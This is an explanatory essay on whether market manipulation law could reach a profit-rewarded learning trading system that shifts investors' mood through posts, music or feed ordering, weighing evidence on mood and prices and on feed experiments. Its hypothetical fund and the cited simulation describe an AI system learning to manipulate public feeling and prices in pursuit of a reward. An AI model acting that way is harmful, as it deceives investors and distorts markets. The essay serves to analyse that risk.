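# Can market manipulation law reach a learning system that moves prices through mood?

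## What would it mean for a trading system to move prices through mood?

Market manipulation is the distortion of the price of a share, commodity or other traded asset for private gain. Baum (2012) writes in *Market Manipulation*, an encyclopedia entry, that attempts at it are as old as exchanges, and dates the first British judgment against it to 1814. The law developed since then is mostly aimed at people who knowingly spread false rumours or stage sham trades. Financial firms are now turning to learning systems, software that develops its strategy by training on a reward instead of following rules that a person wrote. Such a system might learn that it earns more when investors feel cheerful or anxious, and might influence their feelings without being told to. It is unclear whether that would break the law, and who would be held responsible if it did.

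### One fund, three cases

A hypothetical fund uses a learning system to trade stock-index futures. A futures contract fixes the price of a later purchase or sale. A stock-index future does this for the level of an index such as the S&P 500, so it works as a bet on the whole market. The system can hold a long position, which gains when the index rises, or a short position, which gains when it falls. Traders measure small moves in basis points, or hundredths of a percent, and one basis point on a $500 million position is worth $50,000. The fund rewards the system only for profit. The system also controls some content that the public sees.

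People already run a version of this arrangement without the software. Hunterbrook pairs an investment fund with a newsroom, and the plan at its founding was for the fund to trade before the articles came out, using only public information (Nieman Lab, 2024). The fund gained 23% after fees in the first nine months of 2025, against roughly 15% for the S&P 500, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *Success from investing in biz journalism exposes* (Roush, 2026). These returns suggest that owning both the position and the publication can be profitable, but they are not evidence about mood, since Hunterbrook's articles make factual claims that readers can check.

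Much depends on what the content is, so the example comes in three versions.

In Case A the system posts false claims about companies, for instance that a healthy bank has run out of cash. People have done this many times. *Stock Market Manipulations* (Aggarwal and Wu, 2006) mentions Jonathan Lebed, a New Jersey teenager who manipulated stocks eleven times through posts on Yahoo Finance message boards and made $800,000.

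In Case B, the system posts only accurate market commentary but chooses the tone for its effect. On days when the fund is short, it picks true sentences that are gloomy.

In Case C, the system changes content unrelated to finance, such as the music in an app or the order of posts in a feed, without mentioning any security. When the fund has a short position, the system plays slower songs and moves sad stories nearer the top of the feed.

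### How a reward becomes a strategy

The most relevant training method is reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a score. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) describes how the software starts with random actions and gradually learns a policy, which maps each state to the action that earns the highest reward there. For the fund, the state might be recent prices and the current position. The action has two parts, an order to buy or sell and a setting for the content. The reward is the change in the portfolio's value.

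In one common form of the method, Q-learning, the system keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that followed, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in that state, γ discounts later rewards, and α sets the size of each correction. When an action turns out better than expected, its estimate rises and the system chooses it more often. The formula includes the amount of profit but not how the system made it.

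Early in training the system varies everything, including the music. On some mornings it holds a long position while the music happens to be upbeat. If cheerful listeners buy slightly more, the index rises a little, the position gains, and the system raises its estimate for "long position, upbeat music". It then tries the combination more often, and each further gain raises the estimate again. Training has then reinforced a path from content to mood to price to profit, though no engineer named that path and the system may contain nothing corresponding to the word "mood". Byrd gave a simulated agent similar control over its order size and the tone of its social media posts, and it learned to set the tone to its own advantage with no instruction beyond "maximize rewards".

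Moving prices through mood might be more profitable than simply buying until the price goes up, because other people do the buying. A trader's own purchases push the price up and their sales push it down, an effect called price impact. Somebody who raises a price by buying will therefore tend to lower it again by selling, and so buy high and sell low, which Aggarwal and Wu call the unraveling problem. A fund that shifts mood still bears its own price impact when it buys and when it sells. If each costs two basis points, a mood effect of three basis points loses money.

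In April 2025 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* examined the use of AI in trading and warned, in a passage quoted by Gizmodo, that models "might learn that stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" and act to make such events more likely. This was a conjecture, not a report of something the Bank had observed. The running example has the same structure, with a change of mood in place of a market crisis.

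### Mood, sentiment and information

Discussions of markets often fail to distinguish information, investor sentiment and mood. Information consists of claims about the world, which are true or false. Investor sentiment is optimism or pessimism about assets beyond what the facts justify. Mood is a diffuse feeling, such as cheerfulness or anxiety, that is not a belief about any particular asset. Mood may be one cause of sentiment, since a person who feels low for private reasons may come to think shares are overpriced. Researchers also use these words loosely. Byrd, for example, uses "sentiment" to mean the positive, neutral or negative tone of a post about a stock.

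The distinction matters because a false claim can be corrected. The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation* recounts how a fake, AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon set off $500 billion in stock market losses within minutes. The image amounted to a claim that anyone standing in front of the building could refute.

An episode from February 2026 is closer to Case B. Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a scenario set two years ahead in which AI agents have replaced much of the white-collar workforce and consumer spending has collapsed. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) reports that on the following Monday IBM fell 13%, and the software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost more than 9%. The scenario contained no false report to retract, and Citrini had said plainly that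 it was not a prediction. Even so, *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down* (DePorre, 2026) claims that it frightened an already nervous market and was the main reason for the selling. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) says only that a work of fiction may have been part of the cause.

This episode involved more than mood. Many of the stocks that fell hard were ones the scenario named, which suggests changed beliefs about those companies more than general gloom. The scenario also had premises that people could dispute. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* that the trading firm Citadel Securities answered it on economic grounds within days.

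Nobody can answer the playlist in Case C that way, because a mood contains no claim for a company to deny or a regulator to correct. The remaining hope is that calmer traders will notice the mispricing and trade against it, but they may not do so fully. *Behavior Based Manipulation* (Zhou and Mei, 2003) models a large trader who profits from other people's psychology without any false statement or private information. The ordinary investors in the model are more likely to buy after a price rise, and they sell winners at once but hold on to losers. The large trader buys, which raises the price and attracts trend-followers, and then sells to them near the top. Arbitrageurs, who bet on prices returning to fair value, reduce the swing but cannot remove it. The model works through prices rather than feelings, so it is not evidence for Case C itself, but it shows that manipulation can be profitable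 without a lie, at least in theory.

### Where the cases fall among the known kinds of manipulation

Economists usually sort manipulation into three types, which Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale proposed in 1992. In trade-based manipulation, someone moves the price just by buying and selling. In information-based manipulation, someone releases false or misleading information. In action-based manipulation, someone does something other than trade or talk that changes what the asset is worth. *The Economics of Commodity Market Manipulation* (Pirrong, 2017) retells the standard example of action-based manipulation, in which managers of the American Steel and Wire Company sold the company's stock short and announced that its mills would close. After the price dropped, they bought the stock back and then reopened the mills.

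Case A is plainly information-based manipulation. Case B also seems closer to that category, but its information is accurate, and it is debatable whether a chosen tone can make true statements misleading. The closest established practice is scalping, which Baum describes as a financial journalist buying a stock, publishing an unfounded recommendation and selling when the price rises. Case B differs in that its commentary has a factual basis.

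Case C fits none of the three classes neatly. The music moves the price, and the fund's trades only collect the profit. The music conveys no information about any asset, true or false. That leaves the action-based class, whose definition varies. Baum limits it to conduct that aims at distorting the "inner value" of a financial instrument, such as sabotaging a company's factory, and a sad song does no such damage. Zhou and Mei, following the same 1992 paper, include actions that change the "actual or perceived value" of an asset. Case C could fit that definition, since a gloomy investor may well perceive less value. But the definition would then cover much of ordinary life, which also affects how much people feel like buying, and the cases that economists put in this class all involve an event at a particular company, such as a mill closure or a takeover bid that the bidder later drops.

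Other lists have the same gap. Financier Worldwide's *How to think about market manipulation* divides manipulation into outright fraud, the exercise of market power, and uneconomic trading, meaning trades that make sense only because they help some other position. The system in Case C does not need to do any of these.

A definition that ignores method would more easily cover moving prices through mood. Pirrong defines manipulation as intentional conduct that drives prices away from their competitive level, or further away if they had already left it. He distinguishes distorting a price from merely moving it, because honest trading on good information moves prices all the time and makes them more accurate. Music that depresses the index carries no information about the companies in it, so it would count as distortion. The obstacle would then be proving intent. Pirrong notes a dispute over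 aluminium warehouses that allegedly held back metal to earn more in storage fees. The warehouse operators argued that, even if futures prices had moved as a result, they had not acted in order to move them. A fund that asked its software only for profit could offer a similar defence.

### What must be true for the worry to be real

Four things must all be true: mood moves prices, someone can change mood on purpose, a learning system can discover how, and either the law doesn't cover it or the regulator doesn't detect it.

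If mood does not move prices, Case C is of interest only as app design. Mood must also affect the market as a whole, where one investor's bad mood may offset another's good mood and arbitrageurs may trade against any mispricing.

If moods move prices, a system can trade on forecasts of mood even if nobody can change it. For example, it might infer from a run of grey weather that investors will be downcast, and go short. That is speculation, which, as Baum notes, the law generally permits. The worry about manipulation arises only if the system can also change the moods of people who trade, and of enough of them to outweigh the fund's own costs.

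Whether a system can meet the third condition depends partly on how long it takes to detect the effect. Suppose the index typically swings by σ basis points a day for unrelated reasons, and upbeat music, played on half the days, adds δ. Distinguishing the two kinds of day at the usual threshold of two standard errors takes about 16σ²/δ² days. With a swing of 100 basis points and an effect of one, that is 160,000 trading days, or more than 600 years. With an effect of ten, it is 1,600 days, or a little over six years. The wait is much shorter if the effect appears within minutes, since each day then provides many trials. Training can also reinforce a coincidence, leaving a fund with a system that influences the public's mood to no purpose. Learning is more likely to succeed where the signal is strong. *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* (Rauterberg, 2025) reports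 simulated algorithms that learned to push a benchmark price with profit as their only goal.

The fourth condition concerns both the rules and the people who enforce them. Rauterberg explains that a manipulation case in US law has two principal elements, scienter (a guilty state of mind) and a manipulative act. Both are in doubt in Case C and perhaps in Case B, while in Case A the doubt is mainly about scienter. The Bank of England said in an April 2026 letter that it expects the risks from AI in finance to grow, "potentially rapidly", as firms deploy more advanced systems. Its tests will concentrate on herding, in which many systems sell at once and deepen a fall, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). There is no particular reason to expect a herding test to detect a single fund whose software has begun to choose sadder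 songs.

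## Does mood move asset prices?

Mood probably moves share prices, but the effect on a whole market looks small, perhaps a few basis points a day. Several famous findings have shrunk or vanished when other researchers checked them.

The effect of mood on share prices is hard to isolate because good news makes people cheerful and also raises prices, so prices could rise on cheerful days even if mood didn't affect them. Researchers have therefore looked for proxies that change how people feel but carry no information about the economy, such as the weather over the stock exchange or a national football team's defeat. Any link between a good proxy and share prices would have to come from its effect on mood.

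### Sunshine, daylight and football

In 1993 Edward Saunders reported that New York Stock Exchange indices tended to fall on days when New York City was cloudy. The finding got little attention, perhaps because readers suspected a coincidence, and it held up poorly in the last years of his data. Hirshleifer and Shumway (2001), in *Good Day Sunshine*, therefore tested for the same pattern on 26 stock exchanges around the world, using data from 1982 to 1997. For each city they averaged the cloud cover between 6 a.m. and 4 p.m. on a scale from 0 (clear) to 8 (overcast), then subtracted the usual cloudiness for that week of the year so that seasonal patterns in returns would not be mistaken for an effect of cloud cover.

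Hirshleifer and Shumway chose sunshine because one clear morning in Manhattan has almost no bearing on the profits of companies across the United States. They propose that sunshine affects prices through misattribution, in which people who feel good because the sun is out mistake the feeling for a sign that their prospects are good, and become readier to buy shares. Rain and snow disrupt farming and construction more than cloud does, so if economic damage explained the pattern, they should affect returns more than sunshine does. Once the researchers controlled for sunshine, however, rain and snow had essentially no relation to returns.

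Returns were lower on cloudier days in 18 or 25 of the 26 cities, depending on the statistical model. In most single cities the relation was too weak to distinguish from chance, but in the pooled data it was almost four standard errors from zero. In New York the market returned 24.8% a year on perfectly sunny days and 8.7% on perfectly cloudy ones, a gap of roughly six basis points a day over about 250 trading days. A fund that bought on the sunny days and went short on the cloudy ones would earn about half the gap, or three basis points, on each of those days before costs. The 2001 draft reported modest profits after costs, but in the published version Hirshleifer and Shumway (2003) conclude that "fairly modest costs eliminate the gains".

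It is less clear whose mood the weather affects. *Rain or Shine* examines six years of individual investors' accounts in five major US cities and finds virtually no difference between cloudy and sunny days in how readily people bought or sold shares. If cloud does lower prices in New York, it may do so by affecting professionals such as market makers, who continually quote prices at which others can trade. That would be a problem for the fund in Case C, because an app that plays sad songs mostly reaches the general public.

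Daylight is a less convincing proxy for mood than sunshine. Mark Kamstra, Lisa Kramer and Maurice Levi argued in 2003 that seasonal affective disorder, a form of depression that comes with shorter days, makes investors less willing to take risks and so produces a yearly cycle in stock returns. But the length of the day, unlike cloud cover, follows the same curve every year. It therefore tracks everything else that follows the calendar, such as tax deadlines and holidays, some of which have economic consequences.

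Kelly and Meschke (2010), in *Sentiment and Stock Returns*, replicated and extended the SAD study. They found that the timing the theory requires does not match the seasonal pattern of depression in the general population, and that the effect on share prices is no larger in countries where SAD is more common. Kamstra and colleagues have defended their result in a reply. But even if the yearly cycle in returns is real, Kelly and Meschke's findings make depression a doubtful explanation for it.

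Football results arrive suddenly and follow the seasons less closely. In 2007 Alex Edmans, Diego García and Øyvind Norli reported that when a country lost a knockout match at the World Cup, its stock index returned an average of 49 basis points less than expected on the next trading day. They used national teams because a club's results affect its income. Geyer-Klingeberg, Hang and colleagues (2018) explain in *Do stock markets react to soccer games?* that a listed club that loses may forfeit prize money and ticket sales, so its shares could fall for rational reasons. A national team's defeat costs the companies in a national index almost nothing, apart from a few sponsors. The defeat might still distract traders or keep them at home, which would affect the market without any change of mood about the future.

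### Why published effects shrink

Journals contain only the results that researchers chose to write up and editors chose to print. Geyer-Klingeberg and colleagues measured how much this selection distorts the football evidence. They collected 1,126 estimates, including 202 on defeats of national teams, from 37 studies.

Their method relies on the fact that small samples give noisy estimates. Noise should scatter the estimates evenly on both sides of the truth. If researchers mostly publish the results that look like a mood effect, the noisy estimates will instead lean to one side, and reported effects will be larger where the standard error is larger. The simplest version of the test fits the line

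reported effect = β₀ + β₁ × standard error

Here β₁ measures the bias in the reported effects, and β₀ is the effect that a perfectly precise study should find. For national defeats, β₁ was about −1, which is substantial bias by the usual guidelines. The simple average of the reported effects was −33 basis points, but β₀ was only −5 basis points and not statistically different from zero.

This correction can overshoot if World Cup knockout defeats upset investors more than other defeats do. Knockout defeats are rare, so studies of them have large standard errors, and the method would mistake their larger effect for publication bias. However, Geyer-Klingeberg and colleagues found no additional effect when they compared important matches with others. Their estimate of −5 basis points does leave room for a small one, with a margin of error from roughly −14 to +4. The original finding remains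 popular. During a recent World Cup, London Business School, where Edmans teaches, published an article saying that elimination can wipe billions off a country's stock market.

A second problem is that there are too few events. With the same daily swing of 100 basis points as in the fund's example, a researcher needs about 17 defeats to distinguish an average fall of 49 basis points from chance, and about 1,600 to detect a fall of five. The 2007 football study covered 1,162 matches, including wins, in 39 countries over three decades, so it could not have reliably detected an effect as small as the corrected one. The shortage is worse for studies of daylight, because 30 years of data contain only 30 winters. Adding countries helps less than it appears to, because the world's stock markets tend to rise and fall together.

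The third problem is the number of possible proxies. Someone who tests 20 useless variables, each at the usual 5% threshold, has a 64% chance that at least one will pass. In *Predicting anomaly performance with politics, the weather, global warming, sunspots*, Novy-Marx (2014) studied anomalies, which are trading patterns that seem to earn more than their risk justifies, such as favouring the shares of small companies. In standard regressions, the party of the US president, cold weather in Manhattan, El Niño, sunspots and the conjunctions of the planets all had "significant power" to predict how well anomalies performed. If the planets don't affect share prices, these regressions are unreliable. One reason is that many of the variables change slowly, and two slow trends can easily line up by chance.

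The evidence on sunshine is less open to this criticism because cloud cover changes from day to day, and because Hirshleifer and Shumway took their hypothesis from psychology instead of finding a pattern in the data and explaining it afterwards. Even so, Smith and Zurhellen, in *Sunshine and Stock Market Returns*, cite two other research teams, who concluded in 1997 and 2008 that the reported links between weather and returns may result from data mining.

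### The Twitter study

Social media seemed to let researchers measure mood without proxies, since people there describe their feelings directly. The best-known attempt is *Twitter mood predicts the stock market*, by Bollen, Mao and Zeng (2010). They gathered 9.85 million tweets from February to December 2008 and used those in which people described their own state, with phrases such as "I feel" or "makes me". One program rated the tweets as positive or negative. Another rated them on six moods, labelled Calm, Alert, Sure, Vital, Kind and Happy, by matching their words to a list of 964 terms expanded from the 72 in a psychological questionnaire. This gave them seven daily mood series to compare with the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies.

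The first comparison was a Granger test, which checks whether one series helps to predict another. It fits the equation

Dₜ = α + Σ βᵢ Dₜ₋ᵢ + Σ γᵢ Xₜ₋ᵢ + εₜ

where Dₜ is the change in the Dow on day t, X is the mood score, and the sums run over the previous n days. If the γ terms improve the fit, past moods help to predict the Dow in a way that past prices alone do not. As Bollen and colleagues acknowledged, that would not show that mood caused the change.

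They ran the test on all seven series with n from one to seven days, for a total of 49 tests. Only Calm passed the 5% threshold, when n was between two and five. Chance alone would produce two or three passes in 49 tests. Calm's four passes are also not independent, because each test reuses most of the data from the one before.

The second comparison made the paper famous. Bollen and colleagues trained a neural network on data up to the end of November 2008 and used it to predict whether the Dow would rise or fall on each of the 15 trading days from December 1 to December 19. Given recent prices and the Calm series, it was right on 13 days, or 86.7% of the time. The abstract gives the figure as 87.6%, and the press repeated it, but no number of correct answers out of 15 comes to 87.6%.

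Bollen and colleagues compared the network's score of 13 out of 15 with guessing, which would be very unlikely to do as well. But the same network scored 11 out of 15 using only past prices. The evidence for mood is therefore two more correct days, and those came from the best of seven combinations of mood data. When they added the Sure series to Calm, the score fell to seven.

Investors still put tens of millions of dollars behind the result through Derwent Capital Markets, a hedge fund that hired Bollen and Mao as consultants. According to *Shy of the Character Limit* (Lachanski and Pav, 2017), the fund shut down within a year and auctioned its assets for about £120,000, against a guide price of £5 million. Funds close for many reasons, but this one should have been extremely profitable if the result had held. Pav had calculated that a trader who was right about the Dow's direction 86.7%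 of the time would have a Sharpe ratio above eight. The ratio is a strategy's return, in excess of a safe investment's, divided by its volatility. Lachanski and Pav are sceptical of any strategy based on public data that claims a ratio above three.

Lachanski and Pav then tried to reproduce the finding. They bought from Twitter all the surviving tweets that matched the original search phrases. Bollen and colleagues had kept their algorithm private and did not meaningfully answer questions about it, so Lachanski and Pav built two substitutes for the Calm series, one using a standard sentiment-scoring package and the other using a count of calm and anxious words.

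In the original period, February to November 2008, the word-count series showed a weak relation to the Dow, passing a lenient 10% significance threshold at every lag from one to five days. Even this result is generous, because Lachanski and Pav reported the most favourable of several ways of handling weekends and did not correct for the number of tests. They then added tweets from July 2007 to February 2008, which Bollen and colleagues had left out without explanation. With the longer sample, neither series passed even the 10% threshold. A rescaled version of the word count still did at two lags, but the rescaling compares each day's mood with later days as well as earlier ones, so it uses future information.

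Lachanski and Pav conclude that the original result came from fitting noise. They cannot be certain, because the private algorithm might have detected something that their substitutes missed, and outsiders cannot check this. But the relation disappears when the sample starts seven months earlier, which makes it too unreliable to trade on.

The Twitter data may also have failed the basic condition for a proxy. Lachanski and Pav read 3,000 of the tweets and found nothing about companies or share prices. But the tweets could still have reflected economic news without mentioning it, since the same headlines about the 2008 financial crisis could have made people anxious about their jobs and driven down the Dow.

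### Prices that come back

When a proxy might contain news, there is another way to tell mood from information, which is to watch what the price does next. Suppose that the price of a share on day t is

Pₜ = Vₜ + Mₜ

where V is what the share is worth given everything known, and M is a distortion caused by mood. Good news raises V, and the price stays up. Cheerfulness raises M, which returns to zero once the feeling passes or other traders take advantage of the error. The early gain is then cancelled by later losses. If the price rises and stays there, information is the likelier cause, and if it rises and comes back, mood becomes a candidate.

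Bollen and colleagues found that Calm had no effect on the market the next day, but had one that appeared after two days and persisted. This doesn't fit the pattern expected of either news or mood, since both should affect prices quickly. Lachanski and Pav note that in most earlier research, the effect of a shift in collective mood on the market is gone within about a day.

Edmans, Fernandez-Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Music sentiment and stock returns around the world*, measured national mood by the positivity of the songs that people streamed on Spotify in 40 countries. When a week's songs were happier than usual by one standard deviation (a typical change), the national stock index rose by about eight basis points more that week and gave back about seven the next. The mood explanation predicts this kind of reversal. The relation also appeared in daily data, and happier songs came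 before larger net flows into mutual funds, which at least suggests that ordinary savers were responding.

One weakness of music as a proxy for mood is that people choose it. Listeners may pick cheerful songs because the economy is doing well, and then the songs would reflect news. The reversal makes that less likely, since a price response to real news should not reverse a week later. Because listeners choose their songs, the study is also limited as evidence about Case C. The songs are evidence of a mood that people were already in, and experiments would be needed to test whether playing someone a sad song changes what they do with their money.

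Studies using measures of investor sentiment, which are closer to Case B, find similar reversals. Lachana and Schröder measured the tone of market articles on Seeking Alpha, a website for investors' analysis. Tone was related to short-term returns across the market, but there was no permanent change in prices. Sentiment may also magnify the effect of other people's trades. In *The price impact of tweets*, Yang, Fernandez-Perez and Indriawan found that, within the trading day, buying pushed prices up further when tweets were more numerous and more positive.

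A reversal does not prove that mood was responsible. A pension fund that buys a large block of shares in a hurry may push the price up for an hour, and the effect of the false rumours in Case A also fades once somebody corrects them. The test can also miss real mood effects. If a distortion takes six months to fade, the daily return that undoes it is far too small to detect among ordinary price movements. For several of the proxies, the test is missing. In the research that Geyer-Klingeberg and colleagues collected, only the studies of individual clubs looked beyond the first trading day, so that research does not show whether the national football effect reverses.

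### Which assets, and how much

If mood distorts prices, it should distort them most where other traders find the error hardest to correct. Traders usually correct an overpriced share by borrowing it and selling it short. Borrowing shares in small companies can be expensive or impossible, while anyone with a futures account can short the S&P 500 within seconds. Edmans and colleagues found that the effect of music was stronger where short selling was restricted.

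The results by company size are consistent with this. In the football studies, defeats affected the shares of large companies by about nine basis points less and those of small companies by about 19 basis points more, though the difference for small companies was significant only at the lenient 10% level. *Sentiment versus mood* is unusual in testing both mood and sentiment, which it defines as beliefs about a company's future earnings. In its sample of small German companies that had just announced their earnings, negative mood significantly lowered returns over the next few days, while sentiment made no difference.

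David Hirshleifer, Danling Jiang and Yuting Meng took the idea further in 2020 by asking whether some shares are consistently more sensitive to mood than others. They treated some periods, such as January and Fridays, as cheerful and others, such as October and Mondays, as gloomy. Shares that had done relatively well in past cheerful periods tended to do so again in later ones, and to do relatively badly in gloomy ones. This is a better test than a single seasonal average because it makes a prediction about each share. But it still relies on the calendar, and tax, holidays and company reporting vary with the calendar too.

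Evidence about investor sentiment also suggests that optimism distorts prices more than pessimism does. If short selling is difficult, overpricing should be more common than underpricing, because pessimists cannot always bet against the optimists who are buying. Consistent with this, Stambaugh, Yu and Yuan (2011), in *The Short of It*, found that a broad set of anomalies earned more after periods of high sentiment. But Novy-Marx's warning about spurious predictors is especially relevant here, since the problem looked worst for the anomalies that sentiment researchers use most.

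There is reasonable evidence that passing feelings can push prices slightly away from what the facts justify. The strongest single piece of evidence is the music study, which found an effect of about eight basis points in a week for a typical change in mood. The sunshine effect is plausible but contested. The estimated difference between the clearest and cloudiest days in New York is about six basis points, and the main international data end in 1997. A defeat for the national football team may have no effect on the index, and the average effect is unlikely to exceed about 15 basis points. Seasonal depression is a weak explanation for the yearly cycle in returns, and there is no good reason to believe that calmness on Twitter predicted the Dow.

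The hypothetical fund could practically take a $500 million position in stock-index futures, which are cheap to trade, but mood seems to affect broad indices least. Small companies' shares probably respond more, but buying them on anything like that scale would move their prices far more than any playlist could.

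## Can someone change mood on purpose, and by enough to profit?

A platform can shift people's feelings slightly by changing what they see. Nobody has shown that such a shift changes how they trade, and the larger recent experiments mostly suggest that it doesn't. To move a broad index by even five basis points this way, a fund would probably need an audience of about a hundred million people and a stronger effect than Facebook achieved in the largest experiment of this kind.

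In the studies of sunshine, football and music, researchers only observed moods that had arisen for other reasons. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to watch a cheerful or a sad film, so any later difference in trading must come from the film or from chance.

### Laboratory markets

In a laboratory market, volunteers trade an invented asset for real money. The experimenters know what the asset is worth, so they can measure mispricing directly, which nobody can do with a real share.

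In *Bubbling with Excitement*, Andrade, Odean and Lin (2013) ran 48 of these markets with nine students in each. The asset lasted 15 rounds and after each round paid a random dividend of 0, 8, 28 or 60 cents, which averaged 24 cents. It was therefore worth $3.60 at the start, and its value fell by 24 cents each round until it reached zero. The students could see the current value on their screens but still overpaid, as people in this kind of market usually do.

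Before trading, everyone watched about five minutes of video, supposedly to fill a wait. Students in 24 markets saw an upbeat chase scene. The other 24 were split equally among a slow historical documentary, a horror scene and a sad scene from a drama. Only 11 of the 432 students guessed the purpose. On average, the price exceeded the asset's value by 285 cents after the chase scene and by 166 cents after the documentary. Since the asset was worth an average of 192 cents over the 15 rounds, excitement raised the average price by about a third, from roughly $3.58 to $4.77. In a follow-up experiment, excited students who had seen prices rise were more inclined to expect further rises than calmer students in the same market, which may explain the higher prices.

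The horror and sad scenes did not lower prices. Overpricing was 186 cents after the horror scenes and 198 cents after the sad ones, slightly more than after the documentary, though the difference could easily be due to chance. If the same were true outside the laboratory, upbeat music might help the fund in Case C when it was long, but sad songs would not help it when it was short.

In the journal version, Andrade, Odean and Lin (2016) reported results from 55 markets and compared excitement with calm and fear. Excitement again produced the largest bubbles. The university's announcement, *Stock market bubbles* (2015), linked the result to the dot-com boom.

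The finding did not replicate. Huber, Holzmeister and colleagues (2025), in *Do Experimental Asset Market Results Replicate?*, registered their plans and then repeated the main tests from four prominent studies in 166 new markets with 1,544 participants. Only three of the 14 originally statistically significant results replicated, and the effect of emotion was not among them. The average effect was 2.9% of the original size. FORRT's entry on *Bubbling with Excitement*, part of a public record of replications, quotes the team's conclusion that the effect of emotion was "indistinguishable from zero".

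Gotsman, Noussair and Qu (2026), in *Emotions and market activity*, tried a more immersive way of changing mood. Their 247 students wore virtual-reality headsets that simulated surfing in the South Pacific, walking a tightrope over a canyon or sitting in a field of flowers. According to questionnaires, the surfing made people more cheerful and the tightrope made them more afraid. The students then traded a share worth 92 francs, the laboratory's currency. The average price was 265 francs in the happy sessions, 286 in the fearful ones and 298 in the neutral ones. The happy sessions had the lowest price, when they should have had the highest if cheerfulness raised prices, but the differences were well within the range of chance.

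However, Gotsman and colleagues did find that earnings affected mood. Students who earned more in the market were happier and less afraid afterward. This makes it harder to interpret studies that only observe traders' feelings, such as Breaban and Noussair's *Emotional State and Market Behavior* (2018), which used software to read facial expressions during trading. Positive emotion went with buying and overpricing, and fear went with selling and falling prices. A trader whose face showed growing fear was more likely to sell within the next five seconds. Fear might have caused the sale, but a falling price could also have caused both.

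The virtual-reality experiment was too small to rule out modest effects. Prices varied between sessions with a standard deviation of roughly 190 francs, and each video had only 11 sessions. To stand out clearly from chance, a difference between two videos would have needed to be about 160 francs, more than half the average price. The fund is interested in an effect of five basis points, about a thousand times smaller.

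Experiments on individual choices can include many more people. *Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026) used film clips to make people calm, happy, afraid, sad or angry in an online study of 7,000 participants. The clips changed their feelings strongly but had no detectable effect on how much financial risk they took. Alempaki and colleagues also found no systematic effect when they primed more than 1,900 people with good or bad experiences, although participants who felt better took more risk. Mood and risk-taking may therefore be related even if deliberately changing people's mood has little effect on the risks they take.

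In *Do Emotional Carryover Effects Carry Over*, Masters, Lloyd and Starmer (2025) cite other studies in which emotions unrelated to the decision did affect spending, patience and trading. They also argue that people's reactions to natural events are likely to be more complex than the single emotion an experimenter tries to produce. A week of frightening news could affect investors in ways that a five-minute horror clip does not. But the failed replications are a good reason to doubt that mood has a large effect on trading, and laboratory markets are too noisy for experiments to detect a small one.

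### Changing feelings through a feed

The fund would also have to change people's moods outside a laboratory, while they are looking at their phones and can stop at any time. Facebook tried this with 689,003 users for a week in January 2012. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock described the experiment in 2014 in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*.

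Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one such word from a standard list. Facebook withheld some of their friends' positive posts from one group of users' news feeds, and some of the negative posts from another group's. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being withheld, depending on the user. For control groups, Facebook withheld a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

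People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand and slightly more negative words. Withholding negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest difference was about 0.02 standard deviations, or 2% of the typical variation between people. With roughly 155,000 users in each group, even an effect that small is unlikely to be chance. Whether their feelings changed is less certain, because people whose friends seem gloomy may write less cheerfully out of tact.

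The paper caused an outcry because Facebook had not asked the users. The researchers relied on the company's general data policy as consent, and Cornell University's ethics board had decided it did not need to review the experiment because Facebook had run it. The journal later published an expression of concern. Bioethicists led by Michelle Meyer defended the study in *Nature*, arguing that Facebook alters its feed all the time and that condemning researchers who publish would encourage companies to experiment in secret. A regulator has reason to take that argument seriously, since the public learned of this experiment only because the researchers published it.

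A newer experiment is closer to Case C because it changed only the order of posts. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Tiziano Piccardi and co-authors, *Science*, 2025) describes how 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that rearranged their X feeds for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and the extension moved those posts up or down. Seeing more of them immediately made people sadder and angrier. Feelings towards the other party also shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale.

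The extension worked without X's cooperation, so a fund could reorder a social network's feed without owning the network, though it would still have to persuade people to install an extension. The experiment used political hostility, which may stir feelings much more than a slower playlist would.

Neither experiment recorded whether anyone bought or sold a share. Many social media users own no shares, and most owners do not trade on a given day. The feeling must last until they trade, and in the virtual-reality experiment the effect of the videos had gone by the end of a 15-minute market. The feeling must also change what people buy, and the experiments on risk-taking provide little evidence that it does.

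### False news that moved prices within minutes

On April 23, 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow fell by about 1% and recovered within minutes, once the AP and the White House denied the report.

A fake photograph of an explosion at the Pentagon caused a dip in the S&P 500 in May 2023, which news reports at the time put at about 0.3%. The index was then worth some $35 trillion, so the drop was roughly $100 billion, well below the $500 billion that The Regulatory Review gave.

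The largest swing came on April 7, 2025, when shares were falling because of new US tariffs. Posts on X claimed that Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, had said the president was considering a 90-day pause. The television channel CNBC repeated the claim. US shares gained more than $2 trillion in about ten minutes, then lost that gain after the White House called the claim false.

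A 1% move on a $1 billion position is worth $10 million, so content can be profitable. But these posts are examples of Case A, because each made a factual claim that would have justified a price change if true. Two days after the false headline about tariffs, Trump announced a real 90-day pause, and the S&P 500 rose 9.5% that day. Prices also reversed when somebody denied the claim. Some of the selling in 2013 probably came from programs that trade automatically on headlines, rather than from frightened people. Fear may have made the swings larger, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the false belief.

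### Posts written by AI

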